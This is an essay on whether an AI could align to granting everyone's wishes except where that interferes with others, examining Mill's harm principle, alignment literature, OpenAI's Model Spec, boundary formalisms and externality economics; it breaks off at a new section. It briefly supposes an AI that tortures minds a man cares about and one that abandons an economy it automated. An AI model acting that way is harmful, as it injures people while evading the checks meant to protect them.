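# Can an AI satisfy everyone's wishes subject only to non-interference?

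## What is the proposed rule, and what does it take from Mill?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. Half of the problem is finding a technical way to give a system any chosen aim reliably. The other half is choosing the aim, which is called the *alignment target*. Possible targets include obeying the user and promoting everyone's happiness. The *non-interference rule* is another: give each person what they wish for, unless doing so interferes with someone else.

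The proposed rule gives the AI a duty to grant a person's wish, simply because they have it, unless doing so would interfere with someone else. The AI would cure a man's arthritis if he wished for that, but it would not give him his neighbour's house. The rule does not consider how strongly the person wants something or whether it is good for them, though both usually matter in ethics.

### Mill's harm principle

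The limit comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wanted a single principle to govern all the ways society compels individuals, whether through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. His answer, which philosophers call the harm principle, was that society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others (reprinted in Pomona College's *Mill's Harm Principle*, 2024).

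It rules out paternalism, which Mill rejected explicitly: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason or plead with a man who is ruining himself, but they may not force him to stop or punish him for carrying on.

One of Mill's reasons was that a majority is quite as likely to be wrong as right about how someone else should live, because it is at best consulting some people's opinion of what is good for other people. It often judges duties to others well, he argued, because its members are then judging their own interests. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a very capable AI could know better than its user what would be good for the user. Anyone who wants the AI to respect the user's choices even then has to rely on Mill's other argument, that choosing one's own way of life has value even when one chooses badly.

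Mill's principle protects only members of what he called a "civilized community". He excluded anyone below the legal age. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, also excluded whole peoples he considered "backward", and thought despotism over them legitimate so long as it aimed at their improvement. A rule that covers each person drops this second exclusion, and rightly so. The exclusion of children is harder to drop. A four-year-old has many wishes that interfere with no one but that no sensible guardian would grant, so the rule needs some account of who wishes on a child's behalf, and until when.

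### The duty that Mill does not supply

Mill's principle determines when society may stop someone, but it doesn't entitle anyone to anything. An AI that did nothing, and so granted no wishes, would comply with it almost perfectly.

The "almost" is there because Mill accepted some duties to help. He thought society may make people give evidence in court, contribute to the common defence and come to one another's aid, and may make parents educate their children. But these duties fall on citizens and cover only a short list of needs, which is far from a duty to give people whatever they wish for. Mill also thought society should punish people for failing to help only in exceptional cases, and more cautiously than for doing harm.

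Mill's remarks on trade come closer to supporting a duty to provide. He held that selling is not purely private conduct, so society may regulate prices and manufacture without breaching his principle. But he objected, on behalf of the buyer, to bans meant to keep people from getting a commodity. The buyer's claim is only that nobody prevent a willing seller from selling to him, not that anyone must sell. That distinction matters less if one AI comes to control most of the supply, because its refusal then has the same effect on the buyer as a ban. This may be the best argument for adding a duty to provide to Mill's principle, but it depends on how much the AI controls and would not apply where people had other suppliers.

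The two principles differ most when a wish harms only the person who makes it. If a man is drinking himself to death, Mill's principle requires his neighbours not to force him to stop, but it leaves them free to refuse him alcohol. The non-interference rule would have the AI supply the alcohol he wishes for.

So the AI rule must specify whose resources the AI uses, whose wish it grants first when it cannot grant both, and how much effort it may spend on one person's wish. People will probably disagree about these questions more than about the non-interference limit. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out a similar division in human rights. Duties not to harm people have wide support but leave open which goals an AI should pursue. Duties to ensure that people get vital goods and services would settle this, but they have much less support. A duty to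 grant wishes in general is unlikely to have more support than a duty to provide food and medicine.

### What a wish is, and how wishes combine

"Wish" can mean several things. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their objective interests, and moral values. King Midas's request that everything he touched turn to gold shows that instructions can differ from intentions. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want, because the same behaviour could be the best way to pursue many different sets of aims. The non-interference rule could work with any of the first four targets. It would become paternalist if it used objective interests, and it would no longer be a rule about wishes if it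 used moral values.

Much of the debate uses terms from economics. A *preference* is a comparison between options. Ana, for example, prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A *utility* function represents such a ranking by giving higher numbers to the options the person prefers. Ana's numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because both sets give the same order. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many people's wishes into one choice or one ranking, and the most familiar way to do it is to add up utilities. Suppose Ben has the opposite ranking, with 3 for water, 2 for coffee and 1 for tea. With Ana's first set of numbers, every drink totals 4. With her second set, tea wins with 101, though neither person's ranking has changed. Adding utilities therefore requires a scale for comparing one person's utility with another's, which the rankings alone do not provide.

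The *Pareto principle* does not need such a scale. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks the first above the second. Few people object to this at first, but the principle often leaves outcomes unranked. Ana and Ben, for example, disagree about every pair of drinks, so it ranks no drink above another.

The non-interference rule avoids the difficulty by granting each wish separately, so Ana gets tea and Ben gets water. Their wishes would need to be aggregated only if they had to share a single pot.

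### Who has proposed something like it for AI

Gabriel (2020) mentions the harm principle only in passing. He uses it, along with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, to show that a moral principle can let a person give directions within fixed limits. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree about morality to settle on principles, and he does not recommend the harm principle as the target.

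Four years later, the idea had moved closer to practice. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) observe that a number of commentators implicitly appeal to Mill when they discuss what users may do with AI. They write that under the harm principle, very roughly, people could use AI in any way they wish so long as they do not use it to harm others. They cite as an example Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that society should set broad bounds and users should choose within them. This is still a permission to use a tool. Gabriel and colleagues separately say that an assistant serves its user well when it benefits the user, on request, and in the way the user expects, which is a more modest standard for what AI should provide than the proposed rule's.

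They also doubt that a harm test is enough. An assistant may help its user get a scarce opportunity at someone else's expense, or give an honest answer that exposes a third person's private life. In such cases they would consider rights before weighing one party's gain against the other's loss. They think setting the bounds requires public deliberation. They say any bounds must avoid favouring the user at society's expense, and the reverse. A harm principle alone is designed mainly to stop society being favoured at the user's expense.

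Writers on internet forums have gone further and made freedom the AI's whole objective. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a post by an author who claims no professional standing in the field, proposes that a superintelligent AI maximise how free people feel. Each person *i* has a freedom score *f*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the AI maximises the weighted sum Σ *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, where the weight *a*ᵢ rises with age and then levels off. The AI may not lie, and it may not harm a human or separate loved ones without their consent, however much this would raise the total. It may lower one person's score only if that is unavoidable and others gain some multiple of what that person loses.

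Despite its title, this proposal is very different from the non-interference rule. It permits trading one person's freedom for another's at a high enough rate, so it is a form of weighted aggregation. The objections in the comments below the post apply to both proposals, however. One reader pointed out that one person's freedom to bring about a future with X is incompatible with another's freedom to have a future without it, and that there will never be enough resources for everything people want. The author replied that the AI might satisfy each side to 70 per cent, then find ways to reach 75 and 80. That answer works with a sum of scores, but a rule that either grants or refuses a wish would need a further principle for reaching a compromise. The same reader imagined a man who wishes on Monday for something whose consequences he wishes away on Tuesday. He could use up a large share of everyone's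 resources this way without ever wanting anything that concerned his neighbours.

The post's author also holds that people feel unfree only when they are denied something they want that is possible. Nobody resents being unable to levitate, for example. A very capable AI makes more things possible. On this account, each new ability adds to the refusals that people can feel as a loss of freedom, so the duty to provide grows as the AI becomes more capable.

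A related proposal replaces felt freedom with self-determination. The AI would help and respond to people, but would decline to help anyone impose on anyone else. It would also protect a few nearly universal values, and otherwise leave human wills alone. This is closer to Mill, and for that reason it includes little about what the AI owes people.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies already have to answer a version of this question for their products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, listed "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" as a general principle, followed by minimising harm. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained how the two fit together. No user or developer can override a small set of hard rules covering areas such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the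 law. Everything else is a default that people can change. For example, the model can insult a user who asks it to for fun, and it should write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising, but it should not help anyone make a bomb. OpenAI's stated reason, which is close in spirit to Mill, is that a company that trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of the social good would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

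The tobacco case also shows how far this is from a test of interference. Cigarettes foreseeably kill some of the people who buy them and some who live with the buyers. A non-interference rule would have to determine whether a plan to sell cigarettes interferes with anyone, but OpenAI's compliant answer proceeds without settling this.

OpenAI rewrote the document on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as built on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Freedom is no longer among the headings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version still resists paternalism. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its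 Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage on a user about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user is likely to regret sending it, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

Protection of third parties has also changed. Users previously could not override the duty to control and communicate side effects, and Mowshowitz notes with regret that they now can. He also reports an assessment from Claude Opus, a model from the rival company Anthropic, that the change makes no practical difference. The hard safety rules have not changed.

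OpenAI is less permissive about harm to oneself than the non-interference rule. The goals it set out in March include preventing serious harm to users as well as to others. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section in October 2025, which users cannot override, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, which matches Mill's exclusion of the young. None of this is coercion in Mill's sense, because the model only declines to do something. Under a duty to provide, however, the model could refuse an adult in these cases only if the refusal protected a third party.

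Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. A harm principle is a rule of action, so it fits more naturally in a document like OpenAI's.

### The case for the rule

People will go on disagreeing about how to live. Gabriel draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that this would be true even if someone discovered the true morality, because they couldn't reliably convince everyone else by evidence and reason. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful AI would therefore impose it on those who reject it. The non-interference rule lets a monk and a gambler both have what they want without deciding which of them lives better. It can also start from people's existing wishes. By contrast, under coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer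 Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought better, the AI must first work out what those improved wants would be and where they agree.

Many wishes don't conflict with one another, or conflict so slightly that no one would complain. Examples are wishes to learn Portuguese, to sleep through the night, or to have a dead grandmother's letters transcribed. Under the rule, an AI would grant these wishes, as it would under almost any moral theory, and it wouldn't need to compare different people's utility. An AI that granted only these wishes, for everyone, would do a great deal of good.

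The rule requires a shared view of harm. Gabriel and colleagues interpret Mill's "harm" as consequences that injure particular people or set back important interests in which they have rights, so applying the definition requires already knowing which rights people have. Mill considered this difficulty in the case of a religious bigot who counted other people's worship as an injury to himself. He replied that the bigot's feelings about another man's creed carry no more weight against that man's attachment to it than a thief's desire for a purse carries against the owner's desire to keep it. Most readers of Mill will agree, but the bigot will not, and an AI that grants his neighbour's wish to worship has rejected his view of harm.

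## What counts as interfering with someone?

Suppose Clara asks the AI to add two storeys to her house. All the work would be on her own land, but her neighbour Tom objects because he would lose his view of the sea. Under the non-interference rule, the AI must build the extension unless doing so interferes with Tom. The rule doesn't define interference. It could mean frustrating one of Tom's wishes, setting back his interests, violating his rights, or crossing a boundary around his person, and whether the AI should build the extension depends on which meaning is used.

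### Frustrating someone's wish

On the broadest reading, the AI interferes with Tom whenever it brings about something he doesn't want. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare understood harm in roughly this way. According to C. L. Ten's chapter on Mill, available on the Victorian Web as *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, Hare held that to harm someone is to frustrate one of his desires, and he counted as desired anything the person would seek to do, get or keep, other things being equal. Tom wants to keep his view, so the extension harms him. Painting the house yellow would harm him too if he hated yellow, and so would Clara's marriage if he disapproved of her husband.

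Ten argues that, on Hare's definition, a Jew going about his daily business harms a fanatical Nazi simply because the Nazi wants him dead. Hare was a utilitarian who weighed desires against one another, and he expected the victims' desires to outweigh the Nazis' in practice. Ten is less confident that the victims' desires would prevail in milder cases, such as when a large majority wants to deport a minority or deny it some rights. The non-interference rule does worse than Hare's theory here because it doesn't weigh desires at all. One frustrated wish is enough to make the AI refuse, so the Nazi could veto the Jew's request for a stronger lock on his door.

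Under this reading, the rule permits only *Pareto improvements*, which economists define as changes that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, points out that the same is true of Mill's principle if every preference counts as an interest.

Two neighbours may be able to find many Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and no one worse off, but there may be none among billions of people. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make things worse for someone. Cederborg is criticising a proposal under which people's representatives negotiate over what the AI does, but may consider only Pareto improvements. Cederborg concludes that the representatives would have nothing to negotiate about.

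Cederborg's *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) gives the clearest version of the argument. It is directed at a proposal by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), which measures improvement against a world in which the AI doesn't exist. Suppose there are two zealots, each of whom regards the other as a heretic and thinks any powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics as severely as possible. Each considers an AI that neglects this duty worse than no AI. If the AI punishes neither, both zealots object. If it punishes one, that one objects, and both reject an outcome in which everyone suffers. Both also object to an idle AI, because it punishes no one. Even one zealot is enough to cause the problem, provided that someone he wants punished doesn't want to be.

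Among billions of people, at least one such person very probably exists. The argument therefore works against this reading, but only if a zealot's outrage counts as being worse off.

Mill refused to count such outrage, as his reply to the religious bigot shows. He might have meant that disapproval is a slight harm, which the value of liberty always outweighs, but Ten argues that he meant it is no harm at all. Mill held that once conduct harms someone, society may debate whether to intervene, and he clearly didn't want every unpopular act to be open to that debate. The difference matters for an AI that serves billions, because the number of people who disapprove is irrelevant if disapproval is no harm, but a billion people's disapproval could be a large harm if each person's is a tiny one.

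So Tom's dislike of Clara's husband gives the AI no reason to refuse her anything. But Tom's complaint about the view is more than disapproval, because he has lost something he used to look at every morning.

### Setting back someone's interests

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), tied harm to interests, the things a person has a real stake in, such as health, livelihood and property. (He also required that the setback to those interests wrong the person by violating their rights.) On this reading, Tom has a good case if the view accounted for a fifth of the price of his house. He has a weaker one if he merely liked looking at the sea, though someone who had retired there for the view might say he had as great a stake in it as in anything else.

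The AI therefore has to judge which of Tom's wishes reflect an interest. It would take Clara's wish at face value but ask whether Tom's objection concerned something good for him. The rule was attractive partly because it seemed to spare the AI such judgements.

Green shows formally how this reading differs from a demand for unanimity. He gives each person two rankings of the possible states of society, one by what the person prefers and one by how well each state serves the person's interests. Green calls state *x* a *liberal successor* of state *y* if two conditions hold for some group. Everyone in the group must like *x* at least as much as *y*, with at least one member liking it more, and *x* must serve the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well as *y* does, whatever those outsiders prefer. Every Pareto improvement passes this test, since the group can be the whole society.

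Many other changes can pass this test. In Green's example, four people disagree about a single quantity, such as the temperature of a building they share. Two want it higher but would be better off if it were lower, and the other two want it lower but would be better off if it were higher. Turning the heating up is permissible because two people want it and it serves the interests of the others. Turning it down is permissible for the same reason. Every change is a liberal successor, but none is a Pareto improvement. An AI that followed the non-interference rule would have a duty to turn the heating both up and down.

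Green's main theorem gives conditions under which liberal permission and unanimity coincide exactly. Leaving aside some technical ones, they are:

- People's preferences depend only on interests, their own and other people's.
- Nobody objects to a change that leaves his own interests intact and that everyone else accepts.
- One person's interests can vary while everyone else's stay fixed, which is impossible with the shared heating.
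- Some change is possible that everyone both prefers and benefits from.
- When people weigh some individuals' interests against each other, how everyone else is faring makes no difference.
- People agree about how much a given change matters to a given person, for example a move from a hovel to a cottage.

In the proof, these conditions imply that each person's utility rises as his own interests are better served and never falls because others get more of what they prefer, so an outsider who loses nothing has no reason to object.

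These conditions exclude the people Mill was worried about, such as bigots, who object to worship that leaves them no worse off and that everyone else accepts. In a society without bigots or busybodies, unanimity would allow everything that Mill's principle permits. The principle makes a difference mainly where people have wishes about other people's lives that aren't based on anyone's interests. Green is also unsure that the theorem can be extended to education and medicine, where people disagree about how much each part of a good life matters. They may all value arithmetic and art, for example, but disagree about how much of each a school should teach.

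### Worse off than when, and compared with what?

When we say that Tom is worse off, we are comparing his situation with another, which philosophers call the *baseline*. The simplest baseline is the past. Unruh (2022) defends it against its main rival in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, while acknowledging that few philosophers take it seriously. On this baseline, the extension harms Tom because he could see the sea last year and can't now. But suppose he is recovering from an illness and noise from the building work slows his recovery. He is still healthier each week than the week before, so on this baseline the noise doesn't harm him.

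A *counterfactual* baseline handles that case, because it compares Tom's situation with what it would have been without the AI's action. But suppose Clara would hire a builder to put up the same two storeys if the AI refused. Tom would lose the view either way, so the AI wouldn't make him worse off and could go ahead. The same reasoning would permit the builder to go ahead. Klocksiem (2022) discusses another difficult case, in which Batman doesn't give Robin new golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Klocksiem thinks the account can survive this objection. For an AI able to provide almost anything, though, the problem would come up constantly, because every wish it left ungranted would seem to be a harm.

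Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, proposes that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. This clears Batman of causing harm, but it isn't obvious what doing nothing means for an AI that already supplies a town's food and water. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. The AI has left everybody worse off if doing nothing means never having started, but nobody worse off if it means standing idle from the day maintenance stops.

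Even an agreed baseline doesn't fully settle what counts as interference. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) models players who pursue their own interests but may not harm one another. It counts any loss of utility as harm, including psychological loss, and measures that loss from a *reference point*, which can be any outcome of the game.

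The main example is the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so self-interested players both defect and get 2 each.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail take mutual defection, where each player gets 2, as the reference point and let the players take turns. At each turn a player may change his own choice, pass, or stay. An outcome takes effect once both players have stayed at it. Under the no-harm principle, a player may stay only if the other gets no less than at the reference point. Suppose Row switches to cooperating, which gives Row 1 and Column 4. Column would like to stay but may not, because Row would get less than 2. Column's best option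 is to cooperate as well, and both then stay at 3 each.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that from any reference point, players who look far enough ahead reach a *Pareto-efficient* outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. They also prove that every efficient outcome has some reference point that leads to it. One of the efficient outcomes in the prisoners' dilemma gives Row 4 and Column 1. If the players start there, they stay there, because any change would leave Row worse off, so the no-harm principle protects the exploiter. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail deliberately don't argue for any particular reference point. Clara has to win Tom's agreement, perhaps by paying him, if the starting point is his view, but he has to pay her if it is her freedom to build.

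The players also need foresight, because each decision to stay resets the reference point. In one of the paper's examples, short-sighted players go from 2 each to 1 and 0, although every step complies with the principle. Row first accepts an outcome that gives him 0. After that, an outcome that gives him 1 counts as no harm to him, even though he started with 2. An AI that reset its baseline to the present each time it granted a wish could make people worse off in the same way.

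### Violating someone's rights

The baseline could instead be what Tom is entitled to. Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that denying a person what he is due can harm him even if he ends up no worse off than before. On this approach, Tom's loss of the view counts as interference only if he had a right to it.

Some classical liberals turned to rights because they found harm too hard to assess. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) cites the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who complained that a ban on making one's neighbours unhappy leads to "complicated estimates of pleasures and pains". Rights make some decisions easier. English law can protect the light that has come through a window for twenty years, but gives no general right to a view. An AI that followed English law would build Clara's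 extension unless it made Tom's rooms too dark.

To avoid violating people's rights, an AI needs a list of them, and the non-interference rule doesn't contain one. Mill needed such a list too. In Ten's reconstruction, most of what Mill calls harm is breaking the rules that any society needs to survive, such as those on violence, property and promises. A society needs some property rules, but it could survive with very different ones. It could allow or forbid private ownership of factories, and it could bar some groups from acquiring certain resources. Anyone who does badly under the existing rules can therefore claim to be harmed by them, since other rules were possible. To settle such claims, Mill judged the rules by a utilitarian standard.

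An AI could use local law to decide what counts as interference, but it would then refuse wishes that break unjust laws as well as just ones. If it instead chose the rules it judged best, as Mill would have done, it would need a theory of justice, and people disagree about justice at least as much as about how to live.

Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, tries several definitions of harm in terms of welfare and finds that none of them gives a plausible principle. Folland (2022), in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*, replies that the principle doesn't need a complete, problem-free account of harm. That seems right for a court, which can convict a burglar without deciding whether blocking a sea view is a harm. It helps the AI less, because the AI also has a duty to grant wishes. If it isn't sure whether the extension would interfere with Tom, it can't avoid the question by doing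 nothing, because that would mean refusing Clara.

### Crossing a boundary

Some AI safety researchers hope to define interference using the causal structure of the world instead of a list of rights. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, begins with examples such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, which separate the inside of a living system from the outside. He wants to define this separation in terms of cause and information, which are easier for other people to check than someone's preferences.

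Critch divides the state of the world into four parts. The inside of the person is *V*, for "viscera", and the environment is *E*. The boundary between them has a passive part *P*, such as the senses, through which the world affects the person, and an active part *A*, such as speech and movement, through which the person affects the world. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that someone who knows the values of those variables learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Critch calls the boundary a *directed* Markov blanket because influence goes in through *P* and out through *A*.

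Real boundaries leak, so he measures how much. *Infiltration*, or leakage inward, is

*I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*),

where a prime marks the next moment, and Critch combines the values over time, for example by averaging them. The symbol *I* stands for conditional mutual information. Here it measures how much the state of the environment would help to predict the person's insides and actions a moment later, for an observer who already knew the person's present insides, actions and perceptions. *Exfiltration*, or leakage outward, is the mirror image, *I*(*P*′, *E*′ ; *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*). It measures how much the person's insides affect the world other than through the person's actions. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

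*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains the idea with the example of a light shining into someone's eyes. This isn't infiltration, because the light acts on the eyes and only the eyes act on the brain. Murder and mind control violate the boundary, and mind-reading is exfiltration. The definition also leads to Mill's conclusion about disapproval, without needing a moral premise, because a neighbour's worship affects a bigot only through his own eyes and ears.

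Tom loses on this reading, because the extension changes only the light that reaches his eyes. He could win if his boundary included his garden and the air in front of it, and Critch does count fences as boundaries. But a reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) pointed out that property boundaries vary wildly with local law and custom. Using them would bring back the list of rights.

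In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Dalrymple answered a reader's test cases. He uses a simplified model of a person, in which the world acts on the person only through the usual channels. An action pierces the person's boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse. He thinks distracting someone by talking probably doesn't pierce it, but encasing their house in concrete while they are inside probably does, because people can normally walk out into the street. In his view, destroying all of someone's food almost surely doesn't pierce it, and withholding a cure definitely doesn't.

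Because of answers like these, Dalrymple would also give an AI a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water. An AI that granted every wish subject to non-interference wouldn't need those goals, since hungry people wish for food. But it would need a reason to refuse a man who wished to destroy his neighbour's food, and a boundary around the neighbour's body doesn't provide one.

Consent causes a different problem, because a surgeon and a murderer can both cut through someone's skin. Saunders argues in *Reformulating Mill’s Harm Principle* that Mill should have allowed intervention only to prevent *non-consensual* harm. A theory of boundaries needs a similar exception. Critch suggests that a crossing is not a violation if it respects the other party's decision rule, the process that leads from perceptions and inner states to actions. He imagines two single-celled organisms,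 Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex has not violated Bailey's boundary if Bailey's decision rule keeps working and leads Bailey to open up.

But a patient under anaesthetic isn't deciding anything. The surgeon relies on a decision the patient made the day before, so the theory has to specify what a past decision covers and how long it lasts. Dalrymple uses surgery to explain why boundaries need protocols for opening them. Without these, he says, an overzealous AI might protect a patient from the surgeon who is removing a tumour. In 2024 he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics of these protocols.

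People can also suffer serious harm while their boundaries stay intact. Cederborg imagines an AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve. It creates minds that Steve would care about and torments them, but never tells him, so nothing inside his boundary changes. Extending the boundary to everything Steve cares about wouldn't work, because other people care about some of the same things. For example, two people might want an AI to treat the same historical monument in opposite ways. Cederborg concludes that reliable protection has to apply when the AI adopts any preference about Steve, though this would not be enough.

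Another commenter on the post with the test cases expects every definition to face a version of this dilemma. If the boundary is narrow, it is easy to think of ways to destroy people without crossing it, but if it is wide, people's boundaries overlap all the time, and who may cross them depends mainly on implied consent.

Dalrymple himself calls persuasion a weak point. Words enter through the ears like any other sound, so a persuasive advertisement may not count as interference unless it is far more powerful than the ones people already encounter. One remedy he mentions is to forbid autonomous superhuman AIs to communicate with people. That might work for an AI that only runs power stations, but an AI that grants wishes has to ask Clara what she wants built, and if it can talk to her, it can also persuade Tom to drop his objection.

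## What happens when many small side effects add up?

Clara's extension would affect one neighbour a great deal, but many wishes affect thousands of people very slightly. Economists call an effect of one person's choice on other people an *externality*. The usual example is smoke from a chimney.

Suppose each of the 1,000 people in a town wishes for a wood fire. A fire is worth 1 unit to the person who has it, and its smoke does 0.002 units of harm to every other person. (The units could be pounds, so that we can add up gains and losses.) If the AI treats a harm of 0.002 as too small to count as interference, it grants every wish. Each person then gains 1 from his own fire and loses 999 × 0.002 = 1.998 from other people's, which leaves him 0.998 worse off than if nobody had a fire. If the AI treats any harm as interference, it grants no wishes.

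All 1,000 people would agree that refusing everyone is better here than granting everything. But the AI refuses because each fire interferes with other people, regardless of the total. If each fire were worth 3 units, everyone would gain 3 and lose 1.998, for a net gain of 1.002, and the AI would still refuse them all. For the same reason, it would also have to refuse cars, barbecues and piano practice.

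### Why no threshold for a single act works

Every fire has the same effect on every neighbour, so a fixed threshold allows either all the fires or none. The right threshold depends on how many people breathe the smoke and how much the wisher wants the fire, and the non-interference rule ignores both. In this town, a fire worth 1 to the wisher does more harm than good if each of the 999 others loses more than 1/999, or about 0.001, so a threshold of 0.001 would correctly stop these fires. In a town of 10,000 the threshold would have to be about 0.0001, and for a wish worth 5 in the original town it would have to be about 0.005.

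Even a threshold that took account of both would fail if the damage grew faster than the number of fires. Suppose the wind clears the smoke from the first few fires, but each further fire does more harm than the last, so that *k* fires cost every person *k*²/500,000. The town's total gain is then

*k* − 1,000 × *k*²/500,000 = *k* − *k*²/500,

which is highest at *k* = 250. With 250 fires the town gains 125 units, with 500 it gains nothing, and with 1,000 it loses 1,000. The AI should therefore grant a quarter of the wishes, although all the wishes are identical. It can't pick out that quarter by examining them one at a time. It could count the fires already burning and refuse the 251st, but then it would be limiting the total, and favouring whoever asked first.

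### Permits and taxes

A limit on the total can be fairer than that. The economist J. H. Dales proposed selling transferable rights to pollute in fixed amounts. Suppose the AI gives each person in the town a quarter of a fire permit and lets people trade. At a price of 1 for a whole permit, 250 people each buy the three quarters they lack. A buyer gains 1 from his fire, pays 0.75 and loses 0.125 to smoke. A seller receives 0.25 and also loses 0.125. Everyone ends up 0.125 ahead, and people who want fires more than others do can outbid them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called Dales's proposal elegant but regretted that someone must decide centrally how much pollution to allow. An AI could make that decision, but it would need a standard for weighing fires against clean air, which the non-interference rule doesn't contain.

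The other well-known remedy is a tax. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou distinguished an investment's return to the investor from its return to society as a whole. Factory smoke made the two differ, because townspeople paid for it in extra washing, damaged buildings and artificial light. He thought the state could correct such differences with taxes, or with subsidies when the return to society was the larger one, as when a lamp at a private door also lights the street.

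In the first town, a tax equal to the harm would be 1.998 per fire. Nobody would pay that for a fire worth 1, but an old man who felt the cold and valued his fire at 5 would. The tax rises with the number of people harmed, and each wisher decides whether the fire is worth the tax. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as how much they want something, so a poor man who felt the cold just as badly might go without a fire.

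Pigou thought some losses to others shouldn't count. When a factory with better machines undercuts an older one, the owner of the old machines loses, but Pigou argued that customers gain at least as much from the lower price. An AI that tested for harm to each person separately couldn't use that argument, because it would have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. To grant a baker's wish for a better oven, the AI would need some other reason to ignore the loss to the baker across the street, for instance that no baker has a right to keep his customers.

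Pigou did not think taxes were always enough. When many people's decisions affect one another in complicated ways, as they do when a town is built, he wanted an authority to plan the whole. He wrote that expecting a good town from separate speculators was like expecting a good picture if a different artist painted each square inch. An AI that granted building wishes one by one would produce the same kind of town as those speculators.

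### Who is harming whom?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that restraining A from harming B also harms A. Pigou's followers had asked how to restrain A, but Coase thought the real choice was whether to let A harm B or let B harm A. In the town, a man's fire makes his neighbours cough, but he will be cold if they stop him from lighting it. Coase wrote that the aim is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in *Resolving Disputes*, 2023, by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank).

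Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, with crops worth $1 a ton. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it still costs him $3. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

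But the two can't bargain until someone has decided whether the rancher is liable. Coase called this the "initial delimitation of rights". As with Clara and Tom, the AI can't tell who is interfering with whom until it knows who is entitled to what.

Coase also showed that the victim can sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply than the person causing it. Suppose a field costs $10 to cultivate and yields a crop worth $12, of which the cattle destroy $3 worth. If the rancher must pay for the damage, the farmer makes $2. Both do better if the rancher instead pays him $2.50 to leave the field unplanted. Similarly, air filters for the town might cost less than giving up the fires, but an AI that only decided whether to grant or refuse each fire would never consider them.

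All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called "very unrealistic". *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that the four sections that attracted economists take up only seven and a half of the forty-four pages in Coase's article. Much of the rest is about what happens when bargaining is expensive. A town of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs of residents. Coase thought the government might have to regulate smoke directly when it affects a vast number of people.

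An AI in touch with everyone could make those bargains far easier to reach, but some people might still hold out. If each resident had a right to clean air, any one of them could demand most of the gain from a fire in exchange for his consent. If the AI overrode him, it would be deciding what his clean air was worth.

### Acts that might do harm

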